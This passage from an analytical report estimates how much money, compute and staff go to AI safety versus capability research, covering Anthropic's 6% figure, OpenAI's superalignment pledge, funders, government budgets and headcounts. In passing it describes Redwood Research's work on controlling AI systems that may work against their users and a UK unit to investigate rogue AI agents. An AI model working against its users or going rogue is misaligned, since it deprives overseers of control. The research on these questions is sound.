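Here c is the fraction of safety compute that is correctly labelled as safety, and f is the fraction of capability compute that is wrongly labelled as safety. Suppose c is 90% and f is 2%. A measured safety share of 6% then implies a true share of about 4.5%, and nearly a third of the compute labelled as safety is really capability work. If f were zero and c were still 90%, the true share would be 6.7%.

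Anthropic's description of its count as "conservative" also needs qualifying. Its rule for ties lowers the safety share by an amount that depends on how much work was tied. If work split equally between safety and capability used 1% of R&D compute, counting it as safety could raise the share to at most 7%. If it used 10%, the share could reach 16%. The rule, as Soni reports it, also covers only ties. If a job that is 60% about safety and 40% about capability is counted entirely as safety, the count overstates the safety work in that job.

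Outsiders cannot tell whether the week was typical, because Anthropic chose the week, the definition and the labels. It may have picked the week for convenience, and there is no sign that it picked a flattering one. Anthropic intends to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor figures like these. It also expects the figures to shift if laboratories coordinate on slowing down, which is another reason to treat the 6% as a snapshot.

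Some of what a laboratory does for safety would not appear in its compute logs. Gan cites Anthropic's claim, in its share-offering documents, that it has delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep pace. A month's delay might cost far more than a month of safety experiments but use no chips. However, a company has commercial reasons to mention its sacrifices, whereas evaluators could at least verify the share of compute it uses for safety.

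### What the share-offering papers add

Anthropic's S-1 filing of October 2026 covers the company's costs but has no line for safety compute. Tom's Hardware lists three main costs. Cost of revenue is what the company spends to run Claude for paying customers. R&D is mostly compute for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the share that resellers take.

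| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The outlet estimated the figures for free access and for training, research and internal use. By these estimates, the share that went to training, research and internal use grew from about half of the total to about two thirds. Overall R&D expense grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving customers grew about 2.3-fold.

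Gan reads the accounts similarly. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62% and 73% for everything else. The 73% is higher than the outlet's two thirds for the same period because it includes free users. Both shares are only limits on R&D compute, since they also include other uses, such as a lawyer checking a contract with Claude.

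In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, or about 58%, on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). An estimate of safety spending based on compute leaves out the salaries of safety staff, which are part of the other 42%.

The filing can't confirm the 6% because Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans and assesses that pool as a whole, not by workload. Gan concludes that laboratories don't yet keep the accounts needed to audit safety compute. This is a fair reading of the filing, but one company's financial statements don't show all of its internal records, let alone those of its competitors.

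### From a percentage to dollars

The simplest way to estimate the split is to multiply the two disclosed figures. If R&D compute cost $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and 6% of it went to safety, safety compute cost about $356 million and capability compute about $5.57 billion.

This calculation assumes that all $5.93 billion was for R&D compute. It also assumes that one week in July represents the previous six months, although that week falls just outside the period the accounts cover. Finally, it assumes that safety teams used chips of average cost, so that 6% of the computing power was also 6% of the bill. The table changes these inputs one at a time.

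| Assumption | R&D compute | Safety share | Safety compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple estimate | $5.93 billion | 6% | $356 million |
| Anthropic rounded up from 5.5% | $5.93 billion | 5.5% | $326 million |
| Anthropic rounded down from almost 6.5% | $5.93 billion | 6.5% | $385 million |
| A fifth of the $5.93 billion was internal use outside R&D | $4.74 billion | 6% | $285 million |
| Free access to Claude used no compute | $6.57 billion | 6% | $394 million |
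| The average share over the half-year was 4% | $5.93 billion | 4% | $237 million |
| The average share over the half-year was 8% | $5.93 billion | 8% | $474 million |

Whether the week was typical matters more than rounding. A 4% share of the smallest R&D total is $190 million, and an 8% share of the largest is $526 million. The 4%, the 8% and the one-fifth are illustrative values, so the true figure could lie outside that range. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a few hundred million dollars for the half-year.

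Doubling $356 million would probably underestimate Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute, because its overall compute spending was rising so fast. Its compute bill went from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which Gan points out is a doubling every six months. If two thirds of that last quarter's bill was R&D compute and 6% of that R&D compute went to safety, Anthropic was spending about $890 million a year on safety compute, compared with the $712 million that doubling gives.

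The sample week can be priced in the same way. Average weekly spending in the second quarter was about $428 million. Two thirds of that is about $285 million, and 6% of $285 million is $17 million. If spending was still doubling every six months, it would have grown by about a quarter by mid-July, which raises the estimate to about $21 million.

These figures are costs to Anthropic, and the company could argue that they understate the revenue it gives up. It says customers have wanted more compute than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. At that rate, the chips behind $356 million of safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion. That is best seen as an upper limit, because Anthropic probably couldn't have sold so much extra capacity at the same prices, and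 not every research chip suits customer traffic. The same reasoning applies to capability research, so the ratio of capability to safety research stays at about 16 to 1.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a much larger share to safety, 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. The compute was for what it called superintelligence alignment, or aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. Press coverage often shortened the pledge to "20% of OpenAI's compute", but OpenAI promised less than that, and the full terms are ambiguous.

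The base was fixed in 2023, so the promised amount didn't grow with the company. Suppose a laboratory has secured 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a pledge, and its supply then doubles annually, to 200, 400 and 800 units. If the pledge means 20 units in each of the four years, safety's share falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, and safety receives about 5% of the four-year total. If it means 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, the share falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

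"Secured" is also ambiguous, because a laboratory can sign contracts for chips years before they arrive. By late 2026, Anthropic had long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If Anthropic pledged 20% of everything it had secured, that could mean $180 billion, whereas 20% of the compute it paid for in the first half of the year would be $1.8 billion.

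Superalignment, the team meant to use the compute OpenAI had promised, lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

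Those accounts are evidence that safety researchers had trouble getting compute, but they can't show what share OpenAI's safety work received overall, since other teams also did safety work. The pledge would have been hard to check even with full access to OpenAI's records, because it gave no quantity of compute and no yearly schedule. A pledge of a specific number of chip-hours per quarter would have let the team or an auditor check each quarter whether OpenAI had kept it.

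OpenAI's 20% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because the first is a promised share of a total stock of compute and the second is an estimated share of the R&D compute Anthropic used. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Gan cites. At that ratio, 20% of all its compute would be about 27% of its R&D compute. If Anthropic put two thirds of its compute into R&D, its 6% would be about 4% of all its compute.

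### Moving people

A laboratory can also change its priorities by reassigning staff. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly 3% of its staff at the end of September, which thezvi, citing the filing, puts at roughly 5,300 people.

How much of this counts as a shift towards safety research depends on the engineers' tasks, but judging by the three labels, most of it probably doesn't. Reliability work keeps a service running, and privacy work protects customers' data. Security work is more likely to count where it is research on protecting models. All 150 engineers might count under the broad definition in the last section, but perhaps only a few would under the other two definitions.

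The move may not have changed the safety share of R&D staff. If the engineers were outside R&D both before and after it, neither the number of safety researchers nor the R&D total changed. The move still took engineers away from building products, and the laboratory could honestly report that loss on a separate line instead of counting 150 more people in the safety teams.

### Comparing laboratories

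Estimates of how other laboratories divide their compute often don't separate safety work from other R&D. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI separate R&D from serving customers, which gives the total needed to calculate a safety share, but they don't show how much of the R&D was safety work. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, and its safety share could have risen or fallen over the same period.

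In a model of how a laboratory should divide its compute, Gan assumed that 5% goes to safety, citing Anthropic's figure for a single week as a reference point. Gan's 5% is a share of all compute, while Anthropic's figure is a share of R&D compute. Gan allots another 50% of all compute to capability research, so safety gets 5 parts in 55 of R&D, or about 9%. That is about one and a half times the share Anthropic reported. The 5% is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of what is typical in the industry.

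AI companies mostly choose what they disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". A shared agreement could lead companies to publish figures more regularly, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research. It relies on internal controls, independent auditors and board committees, and an auditor could establish that a company's controls work without asking how many chips its safety researchers had.

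Calculating a comparable share for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would require separating each laboratory from the larger company around it. Google also uses its chips to run its search engine and serve cloud customers, and Meta uses its chips to select what people see on Facebook and Instagram. SpaceXAI has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic has committed to at least $114.5 billion of capacity from Google. If SpaceXAI's safety work were measured as a share of all the chips it owns, the total would include chips that Anthropic uses for its own research, some of it on safety.

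## Adding up the money across the whole field

Outside the frontier laboratories, most money for safety research comes from a few philanthropic funders and governments. Their figures are easier to find than a laboratory's, but some include money pledged for future years, and several count the same dollars. The best year to compare is 2025, the last full year with figures for both safety and capability, although safety funding has grown quickly since.

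### Pledged, approved and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, shows how much the stage of funding matters. It valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that is its stake in OpenAI. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

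| Stage | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Assets at the end of 2025 | $167 billion |
| Pledged to AI resilience and life sciences, over an unspecified number of years | $25 billion |
| Grants approved over eight months of 2026 | $1 billion |
| Paid out by December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars |
| AI resilience grants in preparation by mid-2026 | Over $130 million |
| Model safety's part of those grants, if it gets a quarter | About $33 million |

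The approved and paid amounts come from press reports relayed by TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Much of the approved money is unrelated to AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million.

Zaremba gives the $130 million figure in *Resilience in the age of AI* and divides AI resilience into biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Model safety is closest to safety research. OpenAI describes it as independent testing, better industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. The equal split in the table is only an illustration, and the foundation may have approved more resilience grants since.

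The OpenAI Foundation's earlier giving adds almost nothing to the safety total. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, $40.5 million of it to community groups, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it paid out $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning very capable AI.

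### The philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Not all of this pays for research, because fieldbuilding means training people and starting organisations. Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

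These figures are commitments, and the largest grants are spread over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving gave its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If Resolution takes four years to spend its grant, the three organisations will together spend about $98 million a year of the $298 million committed to them.

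The same adjustment applies to the whole programme. If every grant lasts three years and grantees spend it evenly, starting in January of the year they receive it, they would spend a third of each of the last three years' commitments in 2026, or about $506 million. If grants last two years, they would spend about $676 million. If grants last three years but spending starts in the middle of the first year, they would spend about $340 million plus whatever remains of the 2023 commitments. So actual spending this year is probably somewhere between a third and two thirds of the headline $1 billion.

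The most complete list of other funders is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
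| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AISTOF | $10 million | No estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $9 million | $30 million |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | **$1,780 million** |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than its own figure of $351 million, perhaps because the bulletin's compiler used public grant lists that cover more kinds of work. Using the lower figure reduces the 2025 total to $505 million.

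The 2026 column is much less reliable. Longview's $350 million is twice the increase in its website's running total between January and June. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from the $130 million of resilience grants, only part of which is for model safety. A more cautious total would count only the $177 million increase for Longview and the illustrative $33 million for model safety for the OpenAI Foundation. It would also leave out Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose first donors include people and funds already on the list, bringing the total to about $1.4 billion.

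Two informed sources give similar estimates of AI safety funding. Hazell (2026), a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and will exceed $1 billion in 2026. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western AI safety philanthropy totals $250 million to $600 million a year and expects the total to go well past $1 billion next year. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because everyone estimating the total relies heavily on what Coefficient Giving says about itself.

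### Counting each dollar once

Grants often appear in two organisations' announcements. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced more than $30 million in new commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reports that Coefficient Giving had recommended a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI in September 2025.

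Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to its funders' totals would count nearly all of it twice. It would also treat three years of money as one year's, since Coefficient Giving's grant comes to about $9.6 million a year. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count money where it enters the field, and to include a recipient's announced income only if it comes from a funder that isn't already on the list.

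This rule is harder to apply when one funder passes on another's money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), across all its causes, including global health. If some of those donors were also clients of Longview, which advises wealthy people on their giving, both organisations could report the same AI safety grants. The *ai safety funder bulletin* acknowledges such overlaps but says they are unlikely to change the overall picture. Even if all of Longview's $60 million had also gone through Coefficient Giving, which is unlikely, the 2025 philanthropic total would still be $445 million.

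Election spending also needs to stay out of both totals. AI safety groups and individual donors have spent $48 million on candidates in the current US election cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some of the donors are safety researchers, including one at Redwood, but their donations don't pay for research. The money raised by Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by technology executives and investors, doesn't belong in the capability total either. Counting the $48 million as one year's safety spending would add about 9% to the philanthropic total for 2025, even though a US election cycle lasts two years.

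### Government money

The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest government budget for testing frontier models. In 2025, the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year, or roughly $89 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million.

How much that adds per year depends on how long it has to last. Over one year it would nearly triple the institute's budget, but over three years it would add about $54 million a year. Government announcements mix yearly rates with totals. In the same round, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £10 million per year to study AI's effects on jobs.

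The institute's £120 million is also only about 29% of a larger security package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, puts "AI security initiatives" at over £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities. These may protect the public from misuse of AI, but most of the money won't go on studying AI systems. A further £40 million will set up a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Its work is related to oversight but isn't necessarily research.

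The biosecurity programme will also get up to £200 million of AI model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. Companies usually value such gifts at the price customers pay, which can be far more than they cost to provide. Adding them to government spending would count a gift from two AI companies as public money.

The other public budgets are smaller. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. The EU's AI Office mainly enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its total budget would overstate its research spending. In 2025 it invited bids for roughly €9 million of technical work on safety evaluations, under contracts of up to three years.

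Governments also fund academic research through ordinary science agencies. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly with money from Coefficient Giving. Adding the whole programme to both funders' totals would count that contribution twice. University grants are probably the least complete part of any estimate, since a grant for reliable robots or fair lending software could include safety research that isn't labelled as such.

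### Evaluation and oversight within the total

Few funders report their funding for evaluation and oversight research separately. Coefficient Giving's $351 million, for instance, also covers alignment research, information security and training programmes. The best alternative is to add up the funding of organisations that mainly do evaluation and oversight research.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that isn't in the bulletin's table. Spread over three years, that is about $6 million a year. Any money METR gets from funders in the table is already in the total.

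For 2025, funding for the AI Security Institute and CAISI, the AI Office's contracts and METR's Audacious money come to about $108 million, or between 15% and 19% of the safety total below. Redwood's and Epoch AI's new grants would add about $58 million a year. These figures leave out evaluators funded by Coefficient Giving and other philanthropists, but they also include the listed organisations' work other than evaluation, such as the AI Security Institute's work on alignment and Epoch AI's studies of data centres.

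| Safety money from outside the laboratories, 2025 | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $400 million |
| Other philanthropic funders | $94 million | $154 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | $89 million | $89 million |
| US CAISI | $10 million | $10 million |
| EU AI Office's evaluation contracts | $3 million | $10 million |
| Public research grants | $20 million | $60 million |
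| METR's Audacious money | $6 million | $6 million |
| **Total** | **$573 million** | **$729 million** |

The low figure for public grants includes only Safeguarded AI, with its funding spread over four years. The high figure is a guess that also allows for American and European programmes. The figure for CAISI is based on the assumption that its 2025 budget was close to its predecessor's. The total depends more on whether Coefficient Giving's grantees spent their money in 2025 or still have most of it than on any of these assumptions.

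### What Anthropic's stock-market listing may add

Anthropic hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion when it lists its shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*. The listing could fund safety philanthropy only indirectly, if shareholders sell their shares and donate the money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth.

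That could be an enormous amount. Suppose the seven co-founders together own 10% of a company worth $2 trillion, give away 80% of their shares' value evenly over 20 years, and put a tenth of their donations into AI safety research:

$2 trillion × 10% × 80% ÷ 20 × 10% = $800 million a year

That would be more than the 2025 total from outside the laboratories. But every input to this estimate except the valuation target and the 80% is invented. If the company is worth half as much and the co-founders give half as large a share to safety research, the estimate falls to $200 million a year. Their donations might also go mostly to global health, or arrive decades from now.

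The money is unlikely to arrive immediately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets no date for the sale, and companies usually stop insiders from selling shares for some months after a listing. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but says it is unclear how much will come, or when.

Some of the expected donations may go into politics instead of research. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of frontier laboratories to receive large windfalls within a year and argues that many will want to change American AI policy. He worries that they will find only a handful of advocacy organisations to fund. If he is right, "AI safety money" could rise sharply while research budgets barely change, so it would be a mistake to count expected donations as research funding before anyone knows who receives them.

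### Why independent safety work in China has so little private money

Nearly all the philanthropic money counted so far comes from Western donors. ChinaTalk argues that independent AI safety work in China has almost no private funding, mainly because of charity rules rather than a lack of concern about AI.

China's 2016 Charity Law requires charitable work to take place under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government welcomes private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but is wary of charities that set their own agenda. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee this system. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80% to 90% of their funding from foreign donors, but a few years later about the same share came from Chinese donors. A foundation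 in San Francisco therefore can't simply send a large grant to a new safety institute in Beijing.

Domestic giving is also small. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total and individuals 22%, whereas individuals gave 67% of the American total. The small share from individuals matters because AI safety in the West has depended on a few rich people with unusual interests. Past charity scandals have also made many people in China reluctant to give.

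The rules probably aren't the whole explanation. Around a tenth of Chinese donations in 2023, or about $2.1 billion, went to scientific research. One per cent of that would be $21 million, enough to support a good deal of safety research at universities without founding any independent organisations. China also has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*'s count, and ChinaTalk notes that one or two of them could finance a sizeable field. None has done so, perhaps partly because of what Chinese donors care about.

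The Chinese state pays for most of the country's AI safety research. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also builds its own language models. China's counterpart to the AI Security Institute is a network of people already employed at universities and state-backed bodies, with no separate staff or budget. Private funding is therefore a poor measure of how much safety research China does. Most Chinese safety spending is part of larger budgets and missing from the total above, which should be called a Western total.

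### Three totals for capability spending

The largest commonly quoted total is the capital expenditure of big technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 they announced plans to spend more than $600 billion that year.

The four companies' $400 billion of purchases in 2025 includes far too much to be a good measure of capability research. They also buy warehouses, office buildings and servers for ordinary cloud customers, and many of their AI chips answer users' questions instead of helping to develop models. The purchases also last for years. If everything lasted five years, the cost would be $80 billion a year. But the total leaves out researchers' salaries and data centres owned by other companies.

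The second option is the frontier laboratories' R&D expense. This comes closest to what most people mean by investment in capabilities, because it includes staff and failed experiments as well as successful training runs. But it also includes the laboratories' safety research, which has to be subtracted, and it leaves out capability research at universities, chip designers and the new research companies described earlier.

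No complete spending figure exists for the five laboratories. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's R&D expense was $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025, which suggests at least $13.4 billion for the year. Anthropic adds about $4.5 billion, if at least 62% of its $7.33 billion compute bill went on something other than paying customers. That amount includes some free use of Claude and leaves out salaries. The two laboratories together come to about $18 billion, and the total for all five is probably well above that. It would be about $58 billion if Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each spent as much as OpenAI.

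Counting only final training runs gives the smallest total. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and that share can serve as an estimate for the whole field. At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute was about three quarters of combined spending on R&D compute and staff. If OpenAI and the other three laboratories had the same split, their final runs cost about $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion in 2025. This measure leaves out most of the work of making models more capable, and it would make capability spending look smaller if a laboratory did more experiments before each final run.

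Other figures in the accounts are less suitable for this comparison. Anthropic made a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for financing that could convert into shares, according to NDTV Profit. Contracts for future computing, like philanthropic pledges, cover money that has not yet been spent. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, or 14 times what the company spent on compute in 2025. Comparing that figure with safety grants already paid would greatly exaggerate the gap.

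### The ratios

The safety total should also include the laboratories' own research, for which the only recent guide is Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute. If the five laboratories spent between 2% and 6% of their R&D money on safety in 2025, that would be between $0.4 billion and $3.5 billion, which could be more or less than all outside funders spent combined.

| Capability total for 2025 | Amount | Ratio to outside safety money | Ratio to all safety money |
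| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure of four technology companies | $400 billion | 550 to 700 to 1 | 95 to 430 to 1 |
| Frontier laboratories' R&D, without safety | $17 billion to $57 billion | 23 to 99 to 1 | 9 to 33 to 1 |
| Final training runs | $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion | 2 to 8 to 1 | 0.8 to 2.6 to 1 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because it compares research with research. The right-hand column is better than the one beside it because it includes the laboratories' safety teams, which most people asking about safety spending would want to count. That cell gives a ratio between 9 to 1 and 33 to 1. This range doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's 16 to 1, because Anthropic's 6% is one of the assumptions behind it. If other laboratories spend a much smaller share on safety than Anthropic, the ratio could be well above 33 to 1.

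The column for outside money covers only what people who don't work for the laboratories can spend on checking them, so it would be more useful to a government deciding whether to fund more independent testing. However, the outside total is mostly money committed in 2025. If grantees spent only half of the philanthropic money that year, the ratios in that column would rise by about 60%.

The capital expenditure row shows the scale of the AI industry, but it would be wrong to call that spending capability research. The training row is too narrow. At its low end, safety appears to receive more money than capabilities because the row compares every kind of safety work with only the last step of capability work.

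### The claim of 10,000 to 1

A web page that puts the ratio of capability to safety spending at 10,000 to 1 gives over $100 billion for capabilities and $250 million to $400 million for safety. Dividing one by the other gives a very different answer:

$100 billion ÷ $400 million = 250

$100 billion ÷ $250 million = 400

The page's own figures therefore support a ratio of about 250 to 400 to 1, so its headline ratio of 10,000 to 1 is 25 to 40 times too high. The page puts capability spending at "over $100 billion", but the total would have to be between $2.5 trillion and $4 trillion for the headline to be correct.

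The 10,000 to 1 ratio also fails if the capability figure is right and the safety figure is wrong. With $100 billion for capabilities, the ratio means that the whole field spends $10 million on safety. Congress allowed about that much for one small US agency in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant gives FAR.AI about that much each year.

Even with the division corrected, 250 to 400 to 1 isn't a good estimate. The safety figure looks too small to include the laboratories' own research, because Anthropic alone probably spent around $356 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026. The $100 billion figure is more than the frontier laboratories' estimated R&D spending in 2025 but only a quarter of the big technology companies' capital expenditure, so a reader would need to know what it covers before comparing it with anything.

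## Counting researchers and papers

Headcounts avoid some of the problems with funding figures. A grant can sit unspent for years or appear in two organisations' announcements, whereas it is usually clear whether somebody had a research job last year. But laboratories rarely say how many safety researchers they employ, so anyone counting them has to rely on websites, job titles and guesses.

### Counting by organisation

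One way to count the field is to list its organisations and estimate how many people at each of them work on safety. A public list of this kind, last updated in September 2025, puts the field at about 600 FTEs on technical safety work and 500 on non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. The same compiler's estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. The yearly growth between two counts is:

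yearly growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Technical staff grew from 300 to 600 over three years, a compound rate of about 26% a year. Non-technical staff grew by about 71% a year, and the whole field grew from 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year.

These rates reflect both real growth and better searching. Many organisations that the compiler added in 2025 had existed for years, so the estimate for 2022 was too low. The organisations on the newer list that were active in 2022 add up to about 400 technical FTEs instead of 300, which makes growth to 2025 only about 15% a year.

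That rate is probably too low, because the compiler used each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. The true growth rate for technical staff since 2022 is therefore likely between 15% and 26%. At those rates there would have been about 690 to 760 technical FTEs by September 2026, but the recent jump in grants may have pushed the number higher.

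Only 115 of the technical FTEs, just under a fifth, are at organisations that specialise in evaluation or oversight. The list labels three organisations as evaluators: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 technical FTEs, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Another three, including Redwood Research, work on controlling or monitoring AI systems and have 15 between them. The number of people doing this research must be higher, because some oversight research falls into the list's miscellaneous category and some happens inside the frontier laboratories.

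### What the list gets wrong

The compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, staff profiles and publications. The final figure for each organisation was an intuitive guess. People who work in the field have since pointed out both overestimates and underestimates.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. But someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 FTEs, guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very capable AI. The first version of the list also included Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

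The omissions probably outweigh the overcounting. The Berkeley researcher's main objection was that the list covers only people at self-described AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another name. The list also left out many Chinese groups. Another commenter noticed that the compiler's estimates for past years keep going up, and inferred that the 2025 technical figure might be 50% to 100% too low as well. That is reasonable, but part of the upward revision came from the assumption about founding years rather than from missing people.

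Conference papers are stronger evidence that the list misses people. In 2026, the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML accepted 999 papers that one classification project counted as AI safety. The project's researchers retrieved the full text of 954 and found a connection to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder in only 150. Even if they missed some connections, most of the papers came from people a list of safety organisations would miss. Many of these people may write one safety paper and then return to other topics, so the true headcount isn't necessarily six times as high.

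The funding totals in the last section provide another check on the headcount. Funders outside the laboratories committed between $573 million and $729 million in 2025, and the list has about 995 people outside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That is between $580,000 and $730,000 per person, which is a lot for a field made up largely of nonprofits and university groups. Some of the money pays for computing, training programmes and events, and much of it was for later years. But an undercount of people would also make the figure high.

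### Glass.ai's count of laboratory staff

Searching for individuals instead of organisations works better for large companies, where safety researchers are a small part of the staff. In March 2026, Olson asked the London business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to run such a search for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), after the laboratories declined to provide figures. According to the full column in Mint, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It found 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

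Glass.ai used a broad definition. It counted people who align AI systems with human values, keep them secure or stop them from harming users' mental health. It included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay for reports of security flaws. It also looked for safety staff among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Some of these people would not count as safety researchers under this report's definition. Some bug-bounty participants may not be employees, in which case they belong in neither the 373 nor the 11,000.

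The column gives a separate figure for only one company, 119 at Anthropic, which leaves 254 for the other three combined. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI as their main job. xAI didn't reply.

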